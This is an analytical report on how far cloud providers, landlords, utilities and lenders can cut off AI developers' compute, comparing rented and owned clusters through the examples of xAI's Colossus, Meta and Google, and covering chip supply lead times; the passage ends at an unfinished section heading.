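# Owned AI clusters and the reach of cloud cutoffs

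## What a cloud cutoff is and who controls each part of a cluster

A cloud cutoff occurs when a compute provider refuses, suspends or terminates a customer's access to rented computing. Cutoffs matter in AI because a large cluster costs so much upfront that many developers rent. The largest models train and run on tens of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs), which need a fast network connecting them into a cluster to work on one job.

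Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, differ considerably in who controls their clusters. Cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains estimates of how much computing each large developer has. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus cluster in Memphis and runs it itself, so no cloud provider can end its access to those machines.

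A developer that loses its rented cluster can no longer train on it, and its staff lose the models they use for research and programming. Its customers also lose the service, and may well notice first. Hale (2026) reports in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* that Railway, a hosting company rather than an AI developer, blamed Google Cloud for wrongly suspending its account and causing a major outage. An AI developer's provider may also sell the developer's models through its own cloud service. Epoch AI estimates that such sales accounted for roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total computing in 2025, so if Anthropic broke with Amazon or Google, it could lose a sales channel as well as a cluster.

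The developer keeps its staff, code, money and any copies of its model weights (the numbers a model has learned in training) that it holds elsewhere. Providers store their customers' data as well as running their jobs, so a developer with all its weights on one provider's disks could lose the model and the machines at once. If it has a copy elsewhere, it can resume serving customers once it finds enough accelerators.

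In September 2025, Microsoft partially cut off a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, after finding evidence that supported parts of a newspaper report on mass surveillance. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* identified the unit as the army's signals intelligence arm. Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not open the customer's files, and it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

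### Providers as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) describes how governments could use this power. Only a few providers can supply enough computing for a frontier model, and regulators could work through them much as they work through banks to fight money laundering.

The proposal gives providers four roles. As securers, they guard the building, hardware and network, which helps prevent the theft of model weights. As record keepers, they record which machines each customer had and for how long, information they largely have already for billing. As verifiers, they check who the customer is and what kind of work it runs. A provider can estimate the computing a customer has used by multiplying the chips' rated speed by the hours and by an assumed rate of use. Signs such as network traffic and power draw can help it tell a large training run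 from the serving of a finished model. It cannot check finer details, such as which data went into the training, without seeing the customer's code or data. As enforcers, providers can slow or stop a job, reduce the customer's capacity or close the account.

Enforcement is the role that amounts to a cloud cutoff, and cutting off a whole account is technically easy. Heim and colleagues rate it "highly feasible" and note that providers already do it widely. Stopping one particular model is harder, because the provider would again have to look at the customer's code or data to find it.

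A provider that shuts out a customer prevents work only on its own machines. Heim and colleagues consider customers who spread a training run over several providers to stay under a reporting threshold. They think this is hard to do at scale because each generation of models needs roughly ten times the computing of the last. With a threshold just above current models, the customer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity. That argument seems fair when a customer is hiding from a rule that binds every provider. It doesn't help when one provider acts alone, because the customer can then move openly to a competitor.

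A common rule for providers needs government backing, and in 2024 no US authority explicitly required them to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model. An export rule of November 2026 changed this for some customers. Operators that already provide large amounts of computing to companies from China and other listed countries must get a licence within 90 days to continue, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

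Heim and colleagues count developers that own their computers, such as Meta, as compute providers, so that a company could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. They concede that the scheme works less well for these companies, because the developer and provider are the same firm and have every reason to collude on false reports. This weakens both verification and enforcement. The same concern applies to close partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon. The remedies they suggest include whistleblower schemes, direct inspections by the regulator and prudential rules, perhaps with the threat of losing an operating licence or access to the newest chips.

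"Weakens" probably understates the effect on enforcement, because a company that owns its cluster is unlikely to cut itself off. The cutoff would have to come from a public authority or from a firm that supplies something the owner does not make itself. Identifying those firms requires examining the cluster part by part.

### The layers of a cluster

The land and the building form the bottom layer of a cluster, along with the cooling that keeps the machines from overheating. The next layer is power, from the grid or from generators on the site. If a cluster loses either layer, it stops at once, whoever owns the computers.

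The accelerators sit in servers inside the building. The network has two parts. Links inside the cluster let the accelerators work together on one job, and training at scale stops without them. An outside connection carries requests from customers. A developer that lost only this connection could keep training on data already on site, but it could not serve customers.

System software includes the firmware and drivers that make the chips work and the programs that assign machines to users. In an ordinary cloud cutoff, the provider uses this layer to withdraw the customer's permission, without anyone having to touch a server. Operating staff replace failed parts and keep the cluster running. They rarely have a formal right to shut it down, but without their repairs it loses capacity as parts fail.

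A lender can't directly switch off a cluster, but it can refuse new money or claim the equipment after a default. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that after the November 2026 rule, Nvidia had server makers stop shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and bankers stopped issuing credit of about $500 million to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with a deal to supply ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Chip sellers also warned neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators, that they could lose supply if they let Chinese firms rent even part of their capacity, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia Chip Sellers Warn Neoclouds Against Serving Chinese Firms*, which relays CNBC. Both stories rest largely on unnamed sources. If they are right, pressure on chips and credit threatened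 capacity that Aolani and others had yet to build, but did not stop machines that were already running.

### Four ways to hold compute

In ordinary cloud rental, the provider owns the computers and rents them out, either on demand or on multi-year contracts. Customers usually get virtual servers, which the provider's software creates by dividing up physical ones. A customer can also rent "bare metal", which means whole machines on which the customer runs all the software. Heim and colleagues point out that even then the provider controls the network.

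A dedicated site is a data center that a provider builds and runs for one customer. The main example is Project Rainier in Indiana, which Amazon owns. Epoch AI estimates that it held about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with Anthropic as the sole or main user. Amazon can end access there by the same technical means as in the rest of its cloud. But a very large site would then sit idle until Amazon found another tenant, which presumably gives Amazon some reason to avoid a cutoff in any dispute.

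A developer can also buy its own accelerators and put them in a leased powered shell, a finished building with electricity and cooling but no computers. The landlord cannot log in to the machines, but it can lock the door or turn off the electricity if the lease allows. The tenant may then remove its servers, but it needs another building with enough power to run them.

Under full ownership, the developer owns the site, the building and the computers, but it still buys electricity or fuel and often owes money.

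The table lists who, apart from the developer and the government, can switch off or withhold each layer. The entries for ordinary rental largely follow Heim and colleagues' description. The rest are inferences from who owns or contracts for each layer, and a particular lease or loan may assign the rights differently.

| Layer | Ordinary cloud rental | Dedicated site run by a provider | Own chips in a leased powered shell | Full ownership |
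|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Provider, or its landlord | Provider, or its landlord | Landlord | Nobody |
| Power | Provider; utility | Provider; utility | Landlord; utility | Utility or fuel supplier |
| Accelerators | Provider | Provider | Nobody | Nobody |
| Network | Provider | Provider | Telecom carrier, outside line only | Telecom carrier, outside line only |
| System software | Provider, except on bare metal | Provider, except on bare metal | Vendor, updates only | Vendor, updates only |
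| Operating staff | Provider | Provider | Landlord, building staff only | Nobody, or a contractor |
| Finance | Provider's lenders | Provider's lenders | Developer's lenders | Developer's lenders |

The columns for ordinary rental and a dedicated site are identical. Control changes most when the developer buys the accelerators, even if it still rents the building, because nobody outside can then close its account. A landlord or a utility can still stop the work, but less selectively. A landlord who cuts the power stops everything in the building, whereas Microsoft could cut off only certain subscriptions.

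Developers inside larger companies fit the ownership column, except that their parent company can reduce their computing. Google DeepMind, for example, has no outside provider for the computing Google allots to it, but it competes for that computing with Google's advertising business and cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had between a third and two-thirds of Google's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. Google's management could shrink that share at any time, which would be a kind of cutoff, though no outsider could impose it.

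### Measuring compute and power

People measure a cluster's size in chips or watts. Since chips differ, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's newer GB200 is 2.53 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is about 0.66, so the 700,000 chips in Indiana equal about 470,000 H100e. The conversion leaves out memory, networking and how much of the rated speed the software uses.

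IT power is the peak electrical draw of the computing equipment alone, without cooling and other overhead. An H100 server needs about 1,275 watts for each H100 in it, and a server with the newer GB300 about 1,944 watts for each chip. Epoch AI then multiplies by 1.14 for the other computing equipment around the servers, such as network switches, which gives about 1,450 and 2,220 watts. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power can therefore hold

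- about 69,000 H100s, which are 69,000 H100e by definition, or
- about 45,000 GB300s, which are some 114,000 H100e if one GB300 counts the same as a GB200.

The newer chips thus yield about two-thirds more computing from the same supply. These figures are approximate. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.00 to 1.35 for the factor of 1.14, which means the site could hold between 58,000 and 78,000 H100s. In the same model, the whole facility draws 1.1 to 1.7 times its IT power, so 100 megawatts of computing may need a supply of 110 to 170 megawatts.

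A figure in gigawatts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which power it refers to and which chips are included. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this is most probably IT power, assumes a mix of older and newer Nvidia chips, and estimates 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance, which is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's is about 15,800. The November 2026 rule applies above 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 1.1 megawatts of IT power.

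## How xAI, Meta and Google came to own their clusters

Google and Meta owned large data centers for search, video and social networks long before they trained frontier models. When they added AI accelerators, they already had experience buying land, power and servers. xAI had neither the data centers nor the experience when it began in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates who owns the world's AI chips, xAI was the only major developer to own most of the computing it used without having a larger parent company. That changed in February 2026, when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI. xAI is therefore the closest precedent for a developer that now rents its computing and wants to stop.

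### Colossus 1

xAI also began as a tenant. It trained its Grok 2 model on about 24,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle, and the two companies discussed a much larger rental. In July 2024 Musk said that xAI would build its next cluster itself, because its competitiveness depended on being faster than other AI companies. He gave speed as the reason, and did not mention any fear of a cutoff.

The site was an empty factory in southwest Memphis where Electrolux, the Swedish appliance maker, had made ovens. A disused factory already has a roof, a strong floor and road access for heavy equipment, so xAI could start installing electrical gear and pipes sooner than a company building on bare land, which would first have had to pour foundations.

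The chips were 100,000 Nvidia H100s, worth billions of dollars at the time. Musk's other companies helped xAI get at least some of them. In June 2024, CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia emails, that Musk had told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of H100s that Tesla, his car company, had reserved. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them yet.

Power was a harder problem. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per H100, the first 100,000 chips needed about 145 megawatts of IT power, far more than the local grid could deliver to the factory in the summer of 2024. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies Memphis, didn't approve 150 megawatts until that November. xAI filled the gap with trailer-mounted gas turbines. It also installed Megapacks, container-sized batteries from Tesla, to handle changes in power draw that are too fast for turbines. During training,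 thousands of accelerators pause together to exchange results and then resume, so the cluster's power draw jumps up and down within fractions of a second.

Nearly all of this power turns into heat. xAI used Supermicro servers that cool the chips by running liquid through metal plates on top of them. Each rack held 64 GPUs, so the first phase filled roughly 1,560 racks. Musk later claimed that xAI had leased about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States to remove the heat from the building.

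xAI chose Nvidia's Spectrum-X, a version of Ethernet adapted to AI clusters, for the network and gave each GPU its own network card. Nvidia said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. In early September 2024 Musk announced that all 100,000 GPUs were online, 122 days after the start, which was therefore around the beginning of May. xAI says it reached 200,000 after another 92 days. The second 100,000 went faster partly because the building, the crew and the cooling design were already in place. The cluster now has more than 220,000 GPUs, all of them leased to Anthropic, according to Bavto (2026).

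### What the 122 days leave out

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of the prospectus for its stock market listing, compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. The comparison somewhat favors Colossus, because the benchmark is for a greenfield (undeveloped) site and SpaceX says it reused the shell of a factory. Two years also looks slow for 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, puts most current builds at 8 to 12 months, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. Compared with those builds, xAI was two to three times as fast, rather than the six times implied by the two-year benchmark.

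The 122 days also exclude two steps that xAI had to complete before May 2024. It had to find a suitable building, and anyone repeating the project would have to find another. It also had to secure a place in Nvidia's queue when most buyers were waiting for H100s. For a developer with no chips on order, this second step could easily take longer than the construction.

xAI ran as many as 35 turbines at Colossus 1 that the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, said were unpermitted, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. It later removed 20, and the county health department approved permits for the other 15 in July 2025, ten months after the cluster came online. A developer that waited for the permits before starting its turbines would have had idle chips for most of a year, unless it found power elsewhere.

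The end date is also a little early, because "online" means that the cluster could run a job. xAI's engineers still had to fix faults in the servers and network after that.

SpaceX's later projects suggest that it can construct new buildings in hardly more time than it took to convert the factory. According to SemiAnalysis, one called MiniHard took about five months, and another, on a former police training ground, is meant to take four. SemiAnalysis believes the latter would be the fastest greenfield data center ever built at scale. If these figures hold, the crews, the suppliers and the willingness to start before every approval was in place probably contributed more to the factory project's speed than the existing shell did. However, the four months is still a target, and by then the company had two years of practice.

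### Colossus 2

xAI bought a large warehouse in Whitehaven, a southern district of Memphis, in March 2025. SpaceX says that the first cluster there came online in 91 days. Colossus 2 has since become a group of buildings in two states. SpaceX uses the name for its data centers in both Memphis and Southaven, the Mississippi city just across the state line, and treats them as parts of one training cluster.

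The power plant came before the Mississippi data centers. It is in Southaven, about a mile from the Whitehaven building but under a different regulator, and xAI began installing trailer-mounted gas turbines there in the second half of 2025. The county health department handled the permits at Colossus 1, while the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality was responsible for Southaven. In July 2025, the department told xAI that it considered such turbines temporary and mobile and did not require an air permit for them. That may have been part of the site's appeal.

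The company's own size figures combine all its clusters. The June prospectus gives about 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power" for Colossus 1 and 2. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June, citing the company's August earnings call. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) gives later figures.

| Date | Nameplate computing capacity | Status |
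|---|---|---|
| June 2026 prospectus | about 1.0 GW | Stated by SpaceX |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 GW | Stated by SpaceX |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 GW | Stated by SpaceX |
| End of October 2026 | nearly 2.2 GW | Target, unconfirmed on 24 November |
| End of 2026 | 2.5 to 3 GW | Target |
| End of 2027 | at least 13 GW | Musk's forecast |

These numbers cast some doubt on SpaceX's claim in its prospectus that it was the first to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. Colossus 1 has a little over 300 megawatts, so if both sites together had about 1.0 gigawatt, Colossus 2 had about 0.7. The label fits only if one counts the two sites as a single cluster, or counts the power supply instead of the computers.

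If the September total includes no other sites, Colossus 2 had about 1.4 gigawatts by then. Musk's chip count is roughly consistent with this. He claimed on 25 September that 550,000 GPUs were working there, according to *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* from the Russian trade site ServerNews. At the 2,220 watts that Epoch AI's method gives for a GB300, they would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. They would also amount to some 1.4 million H100e, about four-fifths of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

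Musk's claim for the end of the year is harder to believe. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) gives a plan for about 860,000 GB300s in four buildings and quotes Musk as expecting around 1.2 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the same arithmetic, 1.2 million GB300s need about 2.7 gigawatts before cooling. Analysts cited by ServerNews put the available supply at about 1.2 gigawatts from the grid and 1.24 gigawatts that environmental rules allow the company to generate itself. The site's 89 turbines could produce about twice as much as the rules allow. The analysts think the site would have to cover a shortfall of 300 megawatts with its 1,377 batteries and perhaps more outside power. Batteries can carry a cluster through peaks, but they have to recharge, so they can't make up a permanent deficit.

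Musk's targets for 2027 have also changed. In August he gave a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but thought the company would probably reach close to 15. By October he was talking of at least 13 gigawatts of computing. SemiAnalysis considers 13 achievable, having identified more than 9 gigawatts across SpaceX's sites, of which 3.6 are under construction. The forecast seems reasonable and comes from a firm that watches the sites closely, but nobody has yet built close to that much in a year.

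SpaceX began work on about 30 acres across two plots in Southaven before it held permits to control polluted rainwater, Mississippi's regulators learned at a meeting in July 2026, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. One plot is for a $20 billion data center. The other, a former training facility, seems to be the site with the four-month target. The state can fine the company up to $25,000 a day, and SpaceX told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million. That gives the company little reason to wait, since it spent $7.7 billion on capital projects for its AI business in the first quarter of 2026, or about $86 million a day, and the largest penalty it expects equals less than two hours of that spending.

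### The dispute over the turbines

The NAACP sued xAI and its energy subsidiary over the Southaven turbines on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, which lets private parties sue over violations. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) summarises the allegations that xAI installed at least 27 turbines between August and December 2025, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, and never obtained the permits that the law requires before construction and operation. The NAACP estimated that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. It now estimates more than 5,000 tons, presumably because there are many more turbines.

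The company kept adding turbines after the suit began, until there were 69 temporary ones (Engadget, *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*). Under the state's interpretation, a turbine on a trailer can run for up to 12 months without a permit. The permanent replacements arrived late, so the state gave some of the temporary turbines another five months (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). At the end of July, the company agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 (Nguyen, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, 2026). It expects the removal to take a year (Campbell, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, 2026).

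In June the Justice Department sided with xAI, asking to join the case and have it dismissed. It called the data center "a matter of paramount national security". But the Environmental Protection Agency had earlier found that xAI was running turbines in violation of federal law, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to let it end the case. She wrote that Congress meant private parties to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law.

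On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines, which stay on their trailers, are not "mobile sources" like vehicles. That removes xAI's main argument for needing no permit, but the case is still at an early stage. She has not ruled that the company broke the law, and as of the end of October she had not decided whether to order the turbines to stop during the case. Mississippi's regulator says that it is not a party to the case and that the ruling does not bind it.

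Mississippi's permit board held a hearing on 9 and 10 November and upheld the permit it had granted xAI for 41 permanent turbines in Southaven (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). xAI therefore has a permit for the plant it is building, but the lawsuit over its temporary turbines continues. An order against those turbines could take away a large part of Colossus 2's power until the permanent ones run, but would do little harm after that.

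SpaceX seems to expect more sites that need power before the grid can supply it. The Decoder found in the prospectus that the company plans to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines over three years, including $2 billion on mobile ones.

### Meta

Meta has designed its own data centers since 2011. In January 2022 it announced a research cluster with 6,080 Nvidia A100s, and it later expanded the cluster to 16,000. In March 2024 it described two clusters, each with 24,576 H100s, the next generation of Nvidia chip. It built one with Ethernet and the other with InfiniBand, a specialised type of network that Nvidia sells, so that its engineers could compare the two at scale. Both worked well, and Meta trained its Llama 3 model on the Ethernet cluster.

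Experience with data centers did not always help. At the end of 2022 Meta paused several data center projects to redesign them, because AI servers use far more power and produce far more heat per rack than its standard building could handle. A newcomer would have had no old design to replace, but Meta could pause these projects because it already had many other sites in operation.

In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced two much larger clusters. Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, was to be the first of a gigawatt or more and was due to come online in 2026. Meta already had a campus there. To reach a gigawatt quickly, it linked several of its existing buildings, leased space nearby and weatherproof tents into one cluster.

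The tents, which have a light frame and a fabric skin, go up months faster than a conventional building, and factories can assemble the power and cooling modules while workers prepare the ground. SemiAnalysis noted in 2025 that the design left out the usual backup diesel generators. A training run saves its progress at intervals and can resume from the last saved point after a power failure, so an outage loses hours of work, whereas in a building that serves customers it would interrupt the service. A developer that mainly wants to keep training can therefore accept a cheaper and faster building than a cloud company would.

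Hyperion, in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana, is a more conventional project. Meta announced it in December 2024 as a $10 billion campus, and Zuckerberg later said it could grow to 5 gigawatts over several years. No existing building or power supply could support that. The local utility, Entergy, is building three gas power plants for the site, so Meta's timetable depends on Entergy's. Epoch AI points out that outside investors are to own part of Hyperion.

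Meta uses its accelerators not only for frontier models but also to select the posts and advertisements people see on its social networks. Epoch AI notes that Meta credits AI for recent growth in its advertising business. Large chip orders are less risky for Meta because the advertising side can probably use any chips its AI developers turn out not to need. Even so, Meta has not built fast enough to meet its own needs, and it rents capacity from Google and the neocloud CoreWeave.

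### Google

Google went further than xAI and Meta by designing its own accelerators as well as its data centers. It opened its own large data center in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2006. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognizing their speech on ordinary processors would require twice as many data centers as the company had. Designing a cheaper chip specifically for the arithmetic involved looked like a better investment.

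Google deployed its first Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, in its data centers in 2015, after about 15 months of work. That chip could only run models that were already trained. The second version, in 2017, could also train them, and Google began linking TPUs into large groups called pods. It added liquid cooling in 2018. The pods have grown with each generation, and Ironwood, the seventh, connects up to 9,216 chips. Epoch AI counts each Ironwood chip as about 2.3 H100e, so a full pod equals about 21,000 H100e.

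TPUs have made Google much less dependent on Nvidia, whose customers compete for supply. Google still relies on Broadcom to help design the chips and on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. It also buys Nvidia GPUs, largely because its cloud customers want them.

Like Meta, Google can spread the cost over all the businesses that share its computing. Cloud customers help pay for sites that Google can later use for its own models. So Google DeepMind inherited sites, staff, chips and a network that Google had been building for years before anyone trained a large language model.

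SemiAnalysis estimates that the 13 gigawatts of data center capacity SpaceX wants by the end of 2027 would roughly equal all the capacity Google built between 1999 and 2026. Google's total includes ordinary servers as well as accelerators, and SpaceX's figure is still a target. If SpaceX gets anywhere near it, a long history of building data centers will have been less of an advantage than it appeared in 2024. Google has agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX.

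### What a newcomer could copy

Buildings are the easiest part to copy. Vacant factories and warehouses exist in many places, and Meta's tents show that a cluster doesn't need much of a building. Leased space would also do, since the tenant would still own the accelerators. Sites with enough power are scarce. xAI got around this with mobile turbines, which anyone with money can order, but part of its speed came from running them without air permits. That would be riskier for a newcomer today, because a federal judge has rejected the argument that turbines count as mobile because they sit on trailers. The Justice Department sided with xAI, but a developer that had just lost its cloud access at the government's request couldn't count on that support and would presumably face the government as an opponent.

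Getting the money is harder. Google and Meta pay for their clusters largely out of advertising revenue. xAI had no such income and spent far more than it earned. In 2025 the AI business that SpaceX now reports, which includes the social network X, had $3.2 billion in revenue, lost $6.4 billion from operations and spent $12.7 billion on capital projects. In the first quarter of 2026 its capital spending exceeded the revenue of all of SpaceX. Investors accepted this from Musk and might accept it from another developer with a leading model and many customers, but probably not from a small one.

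The relationship with chip vendors is harder still. Musk said in August 2026 that he had an "understanding" with Nvidia under which SpaceX would receive "a very significant percentage" of its GPUs in 2027. This is his own account, and the understanding may not be a contract. But he could hardly make the claim without a record of buying hundreds of thousands of chips and getting them running quickly, which gives a vendor some reason to prioritize a customer. He can also call on his other companies, and few other founders have a battery manufacturer among theirs. Tesla supplied the batteries and gave up chips, and SemiAnalysis expects it to supply prefabricated electrical and cooling systems.

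A newcomer can't copy Google's chip programme quickly enough to be useful. The first TPU took only 15 months, but it did a narrower job, and Google already had the data centers to house it and the software engineers to adapt its services to it. Other companies can now buy TPUs, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to acquire a large number of them in 2026. That would give Anthropic its own accelerators without ten years of chip design, though it would then depend on Google, a direct competitor, for the next generation.

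An existing data center business helps a company build its own AI cluster but isn't necessary. It gave Meta and Google trained staff, tested designs, relationships with utilities and other uses for surplus chips. xAI had none of these in early 2024 and still built one of the largest clusters in the world within the year. But xAI was expanding by choice, had investors behind it and could still use the machines it had rented earlier. A developer that had just lost its cloud access would have to do the same work with its models offline and its revenue falling.

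## Getting the chips: lead times and vendor allocation

A developer that wants to replace a rented cluster with its own has to buy accelerators while demand exceeds supply. Suppose it orders 100,000 Nvidia GB300s, which would need about 220 megawatts of IT power. NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that the company earns about $25 billion per gigawatt of this generation, so the order would be worth roughly $5.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's data center business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or about $5.5 billion every five days. Nvidia could therefore fill the order quickly if it put this buyer first, so the wait depends mostly on how many other customers are ahead.

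### From wafer to rack

TSMC makes the GPU chips on round slices of silicon called wafers. Meanwhile, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep a GPU busy. TSMC or a subcontractor then mounts the GPU chips and the memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Server makers then build the finished packages into racks of 72 GPUs, test the racks and ship them.

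| Step | Needed for 100,000 GPUs | Rough processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | At least 3,300 | 3 to 5 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | 800,000 stacks | 5 to 7 months, alongside the wafers |
| Advanced packaging | 100,000 packages | About 2 months |
| Server assembly and testing | About 1,390 racks | 1 to 2 months |
| Shipping | About 1,390 racks | Days by air, weeks by sea |

The times are approximate and assume that each supplier starts at once. Memory takes longer than the wafers, so an order that began from nothing would take about 8 to 12 months even if no other customers were waiting.

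Suppliers don't publish how long a new order waits before each step begins, but other evidence shows where the queues are. TSMC was short of both its most advanced production lines and CoWoS capacity in September 2026, according to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Nvidia and Apple take most of both. The shortage includes the 3-nanometre lines that make Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPUs. TSMC is adding capacity, but two of its planned factories would do little for a buyer who needs chips in 2027. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC's second factory in Arizona won't start production until the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan won't start until the first half of 2028.

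A shortage of packaging can delay deliveries even when the chips are finished, as Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* points out. TSMC told investors in October that it would work with customers to provide enough CoWoS capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Nvidia is also paying for capacity elsewhere. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) describes a deal worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and billions more for expansion at its competitor SPIL.

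Memory appears to be the main bottleneck. Nvidia told investors in August that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would rise further in 2027. Over the next three months, its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity grew from $279 billion to $390 billion, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. Hyperstack, a cloud company, also names memory as the first bottleneck and packaging as the second. Prices may exaggerate the gap between the two, though, because memory makers raise prices sharply in a shortage, whereas TSMC tends to ration its capacity, which is harder to see from outside.

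Server assembly is the step a buyer can influence most. Nvidia supplied server makers with a complete circuit board for the GB200, but SemiAnalysis expected it to supply only the GPU module, the main processor and a management chip for the GB300. The buyer or its server maker would have to find the other parts. A newcomer in a hurry would probably do best to accept a server maker's standard design.

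### Quoted lead times

Published lead times usually cover the whole supply chain, and they change quickly. UBS analysts put the wait for Nvidia's GPUs at 8 to 11 months in late 2023 and at 3 to 4 months soon afterwards, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's supply chain has 'massive improvement' in AI GPU deliveries*. For mid-2026, Hyperstack and the finance newsletter longyield both give 36 to 52 weeks. They may share a source, and Hyperstack rents out GPUs, so it benefits if buyers think getting their own takes too long. The range is still plausible, because an order from scratch would take about that long.

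Some buyers wait much less. In early 2026 the reseller Viperatech quoted 8 to 20 weeks for standard servers with B200s, an earlier Blackwell chip, and more than 26 weeks for custom ones. Short waits are possible because Nvidia has chips made before customers order them. It commits to wafers, memory and packaging long in advance, including $203 billion for the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, and decides later which customers get the chips. A reseller can offer small numbers from this supply, but a buyer of 100,000 needs Nvidia to set aside part of its planned production.

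### How Nvidia divides its supply

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until 11 November 2026, said in February 2024 that the company does its best to "allocate fairly" (Robison 2024). He gave more detail to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. Nvidia first works with customers to forecast their needs. Customers must then place a purchase order, and Nvidia generally fills orders as they arrive, though it may serve a later customer first if the earlier one's data center isn't ready. Huang said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and keeps to its quoted prices even if demand soars.

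Nvidia seems to have kept its promise about quoted prices, though new buyers now pay more. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above* (2026) reported the increases in August. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, said in November the company had honored existing orders at the old prices even though its own costs had risen. Ordering early therefore secures a price as well as a place in the queue.

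The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, doesn't believe Huang's account of the queue. He argues that for years Nvidia charged less than buyers would have paid, so demand was many times supply and Nvidia had to choose among customers. He thinks Nvidia would have raised its prices if it had been indifferent between them, and that a strict queue would have produced a different pattern of deliveries. He says he has no inside information, but he owns Nvidia shares and so has no obvious reason to disparage the company. Patel suggested to Huang that Nvidia steers chips to neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda to keep the market divided. Huang denied it, though he had said earlier in the interview that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support.

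The critics are probably right that Nvidia has a good deal of discretion over allocation, since it judges whose data center is ready. But this matters less than one might expect to a developer that has just lost its cloud provider. Even a strict queue would put that developer last, because it has given Nvidia no forecast, placed no order and prepared no building. Favoritism might help it, since Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier developers and its engineers already help them optimize their software, which gives it reasons to rescue one in trouble. But Nvidia would also have to consider its hyperscaler customers, one of which may be the provider that cut the developer off.

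### What commitments buy

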